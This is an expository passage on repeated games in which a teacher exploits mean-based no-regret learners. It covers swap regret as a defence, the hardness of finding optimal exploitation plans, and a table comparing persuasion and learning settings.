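Suppose the teacher plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that chooses the action with the best total so far. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, and Mid's total falls to −500. After the switch to Bottom, Left soon falls behind, and Right leads with a total of 0. Mid is now the best response and gains 1 in every round, but it needs all 500 rounds to get back to 0. The learner plays Right in 495 rounds, and the teacher earns 990.

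Every payoff the learner saw was genuine. The teacher spent 500 rounds giving Mid a bad record and then profited because the learner still counted those rounds. The learner also has no regret, because its total payoff is 0 and no single action would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds.

The trick works against any mean-based learner, one that rarely chooses an action whose past total is clearly behind another's. Several popular no-regret methods are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions with better records. Deng and colleagues describe the teacher's task as a control problem in which the teacher steers a state made up of the learner's running totals. A teacher of step-by-step learners plans its sequence of examples similarly.

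### A learning rule that limits the teacher

A learner can protect itself by meeting a stricter standard. Swap regret compares the learner's record with what it would have earned by replacing each action with another of its choice wherever it occurred:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(a_t,\pi(b_t))-u(a_t,b_t)\big],$$

where $\pi$ assigns a replacement to every action. In the game above, the learner would have gained 495 by playing Mid in every round in which it played Right. Its ordinary regret was zero, but its swap regret was about half the number of rounds.

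If a learner's swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the teacher can't earn more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run. Deng and colleagues prove this by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the teacher played some mixture of moves. If the learner has almost no swap regret, Right must have been close to a best response to that mixture. The teacher therefore earned about as much in those rounds as it could have by committing to the mixture, which is at most its Stackelberg value. The same holds for every other action.

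The learner has this protection without meeting the stricter standard in two situations. If the learner has only two actions, having no regret implies having no swap regret. If the teacher's gain is always the learner's loss, ordinary no-regret learning is enough. As with the judge, a purely adversarial teacher is less of a threat than one with its own goals. The teacher in the example gained 990 while the learner did no worse than it would have with its best single action.

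*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* showed in 2022 that low swap regret is also necessary to hold the teacher to its Stackelberg value. For any learner without it, there is some game in which a teacher earns more than that value by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. The constructed game may give the teacher far more moves than the learner, 1,024 if the learner has ten, so the result doesn't show that every such learner can be exploited in an ordinary game.

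Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, extended these results to persuasion. Their prosecutor does not commit to an investigation, and the judge learns from experience how to respond to each kind of report. If the judge has low swap regret, the prosecutor's average success settles at the value he would get by committing, here 60%. If the judge's average swap regret is 0.01, the prosecutor can exceed that value by an amount of order 0.01 but may fall short by an amount of order 0.1, the square root of the regret. With a mean-based judge, a prosecutor can sometimes do significantly better than by committing.

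Lin and Chen point out that this protection can fail if the learner has private information, such as how much a bidder in an auction values an item. When a teacher faces several learners at once, the teacher may be the one who loses. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the teacher earns less than its Stackelberg value.

### How hard it is to exploit a learner

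The plan of 500 rounds of Top and 500 of Bottom was easy to find because the game is tiny. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) showed that finding the best plan against multiplicative weights is hard in general, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proved the same for a broad range of mean-based learners. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best plan, even if the teacher knows the learner's rule exactly and may randomise its moves.

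The proof takes a hard problem, finding a large set of points in a network with no links between them, and turns it into a game for the teacher. The teacher must activate a point before it can get any reward from it, and activating two linked points limits its total reward. A nearly optimal plan would therefore identify a large set of unlinked points, which no known method can do efficiently in every case.

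This is weak protection for a learner, because the hard games are artificial and grow with the number of rounds, and a teacher doesn't need a nearly optimal plan to get more than its Stackelberg value.

The reverse is true when one side's gain is the other's loss: the teacher has little to gain but can easily get most of it. If it knows the learner's current probabilities, it can play its best response in every round, and its total will be within the learner's regret bound of what the best possible plan would earn. Part of this gain comes from the learner's slowness to drop bad actions, and part comes from the learner's delayed reaction to changes in the teacher's play, which lets a teacher profit even in rock-paper-scissors.

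A teacher that doesn't know the learner's payoffs or algorithm has to discover them by playing. Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* that against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds needed to find even an approximate Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially with the number of moves available. They show that an accurate simulator of the learner can reduce this to a manageable number in many games. But if the teacher relies on a prediction of the learner's payoffs that might be wrong, no method can generally guarantee both nearly the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and no regret when it is bad. A learner can therefore gain some protection by keeping its payoffs and algorithm secret.

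### Order of moves, knowledge and control

In the table, "motive" means the teacher's goal. The last two rows assume that the teacher knows the learner's payoffs, and a teacher that exploits a mean-based learner must also anticipate the learner's choices.

| Setting | Who moves first | What each side knows | Permitted data | Who controls the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | The teacher, who can predict the response | The teacher knows the algorithm; the learner knows nothing about the teacher | Whatever the rules allow, possibly including false labels | The teacher, anywhere in the reachable set |
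| Bayesian persuasion | The teacher commits to an investigation before seeing the result | Both know the prior, the investigation and the motive | The full result | The teacher keeps much or all of the gain, but the learner does no worse than with no evidence |
| Cheap talk | The teacher, after seeing the truth | The learner knows the motive but can't check the message | Any message | Shared; the message becomes vaguer as interests diverge |
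| Verifiable disclosure | The teacher, after seeing the truth | The learner knows the motive and that the teacher has proof | True statements, which may be vague or incomplete | The learner, who can infer the truth if proof is free |
| Repeated play, mean-based learner | Both move at once in each round, but the learner is predictable | The learner knows its own past payoffs | The teacher's actual moves | The teacher, who can exceed its Stackelberg value in some games |
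| Repeated play, learner with low swap regret | Both move at once in each round | The learner knows its own past payoffs | The teacher's actual moves | The teacher gets about its Stackelberg value and no more, unless the learner has private information |
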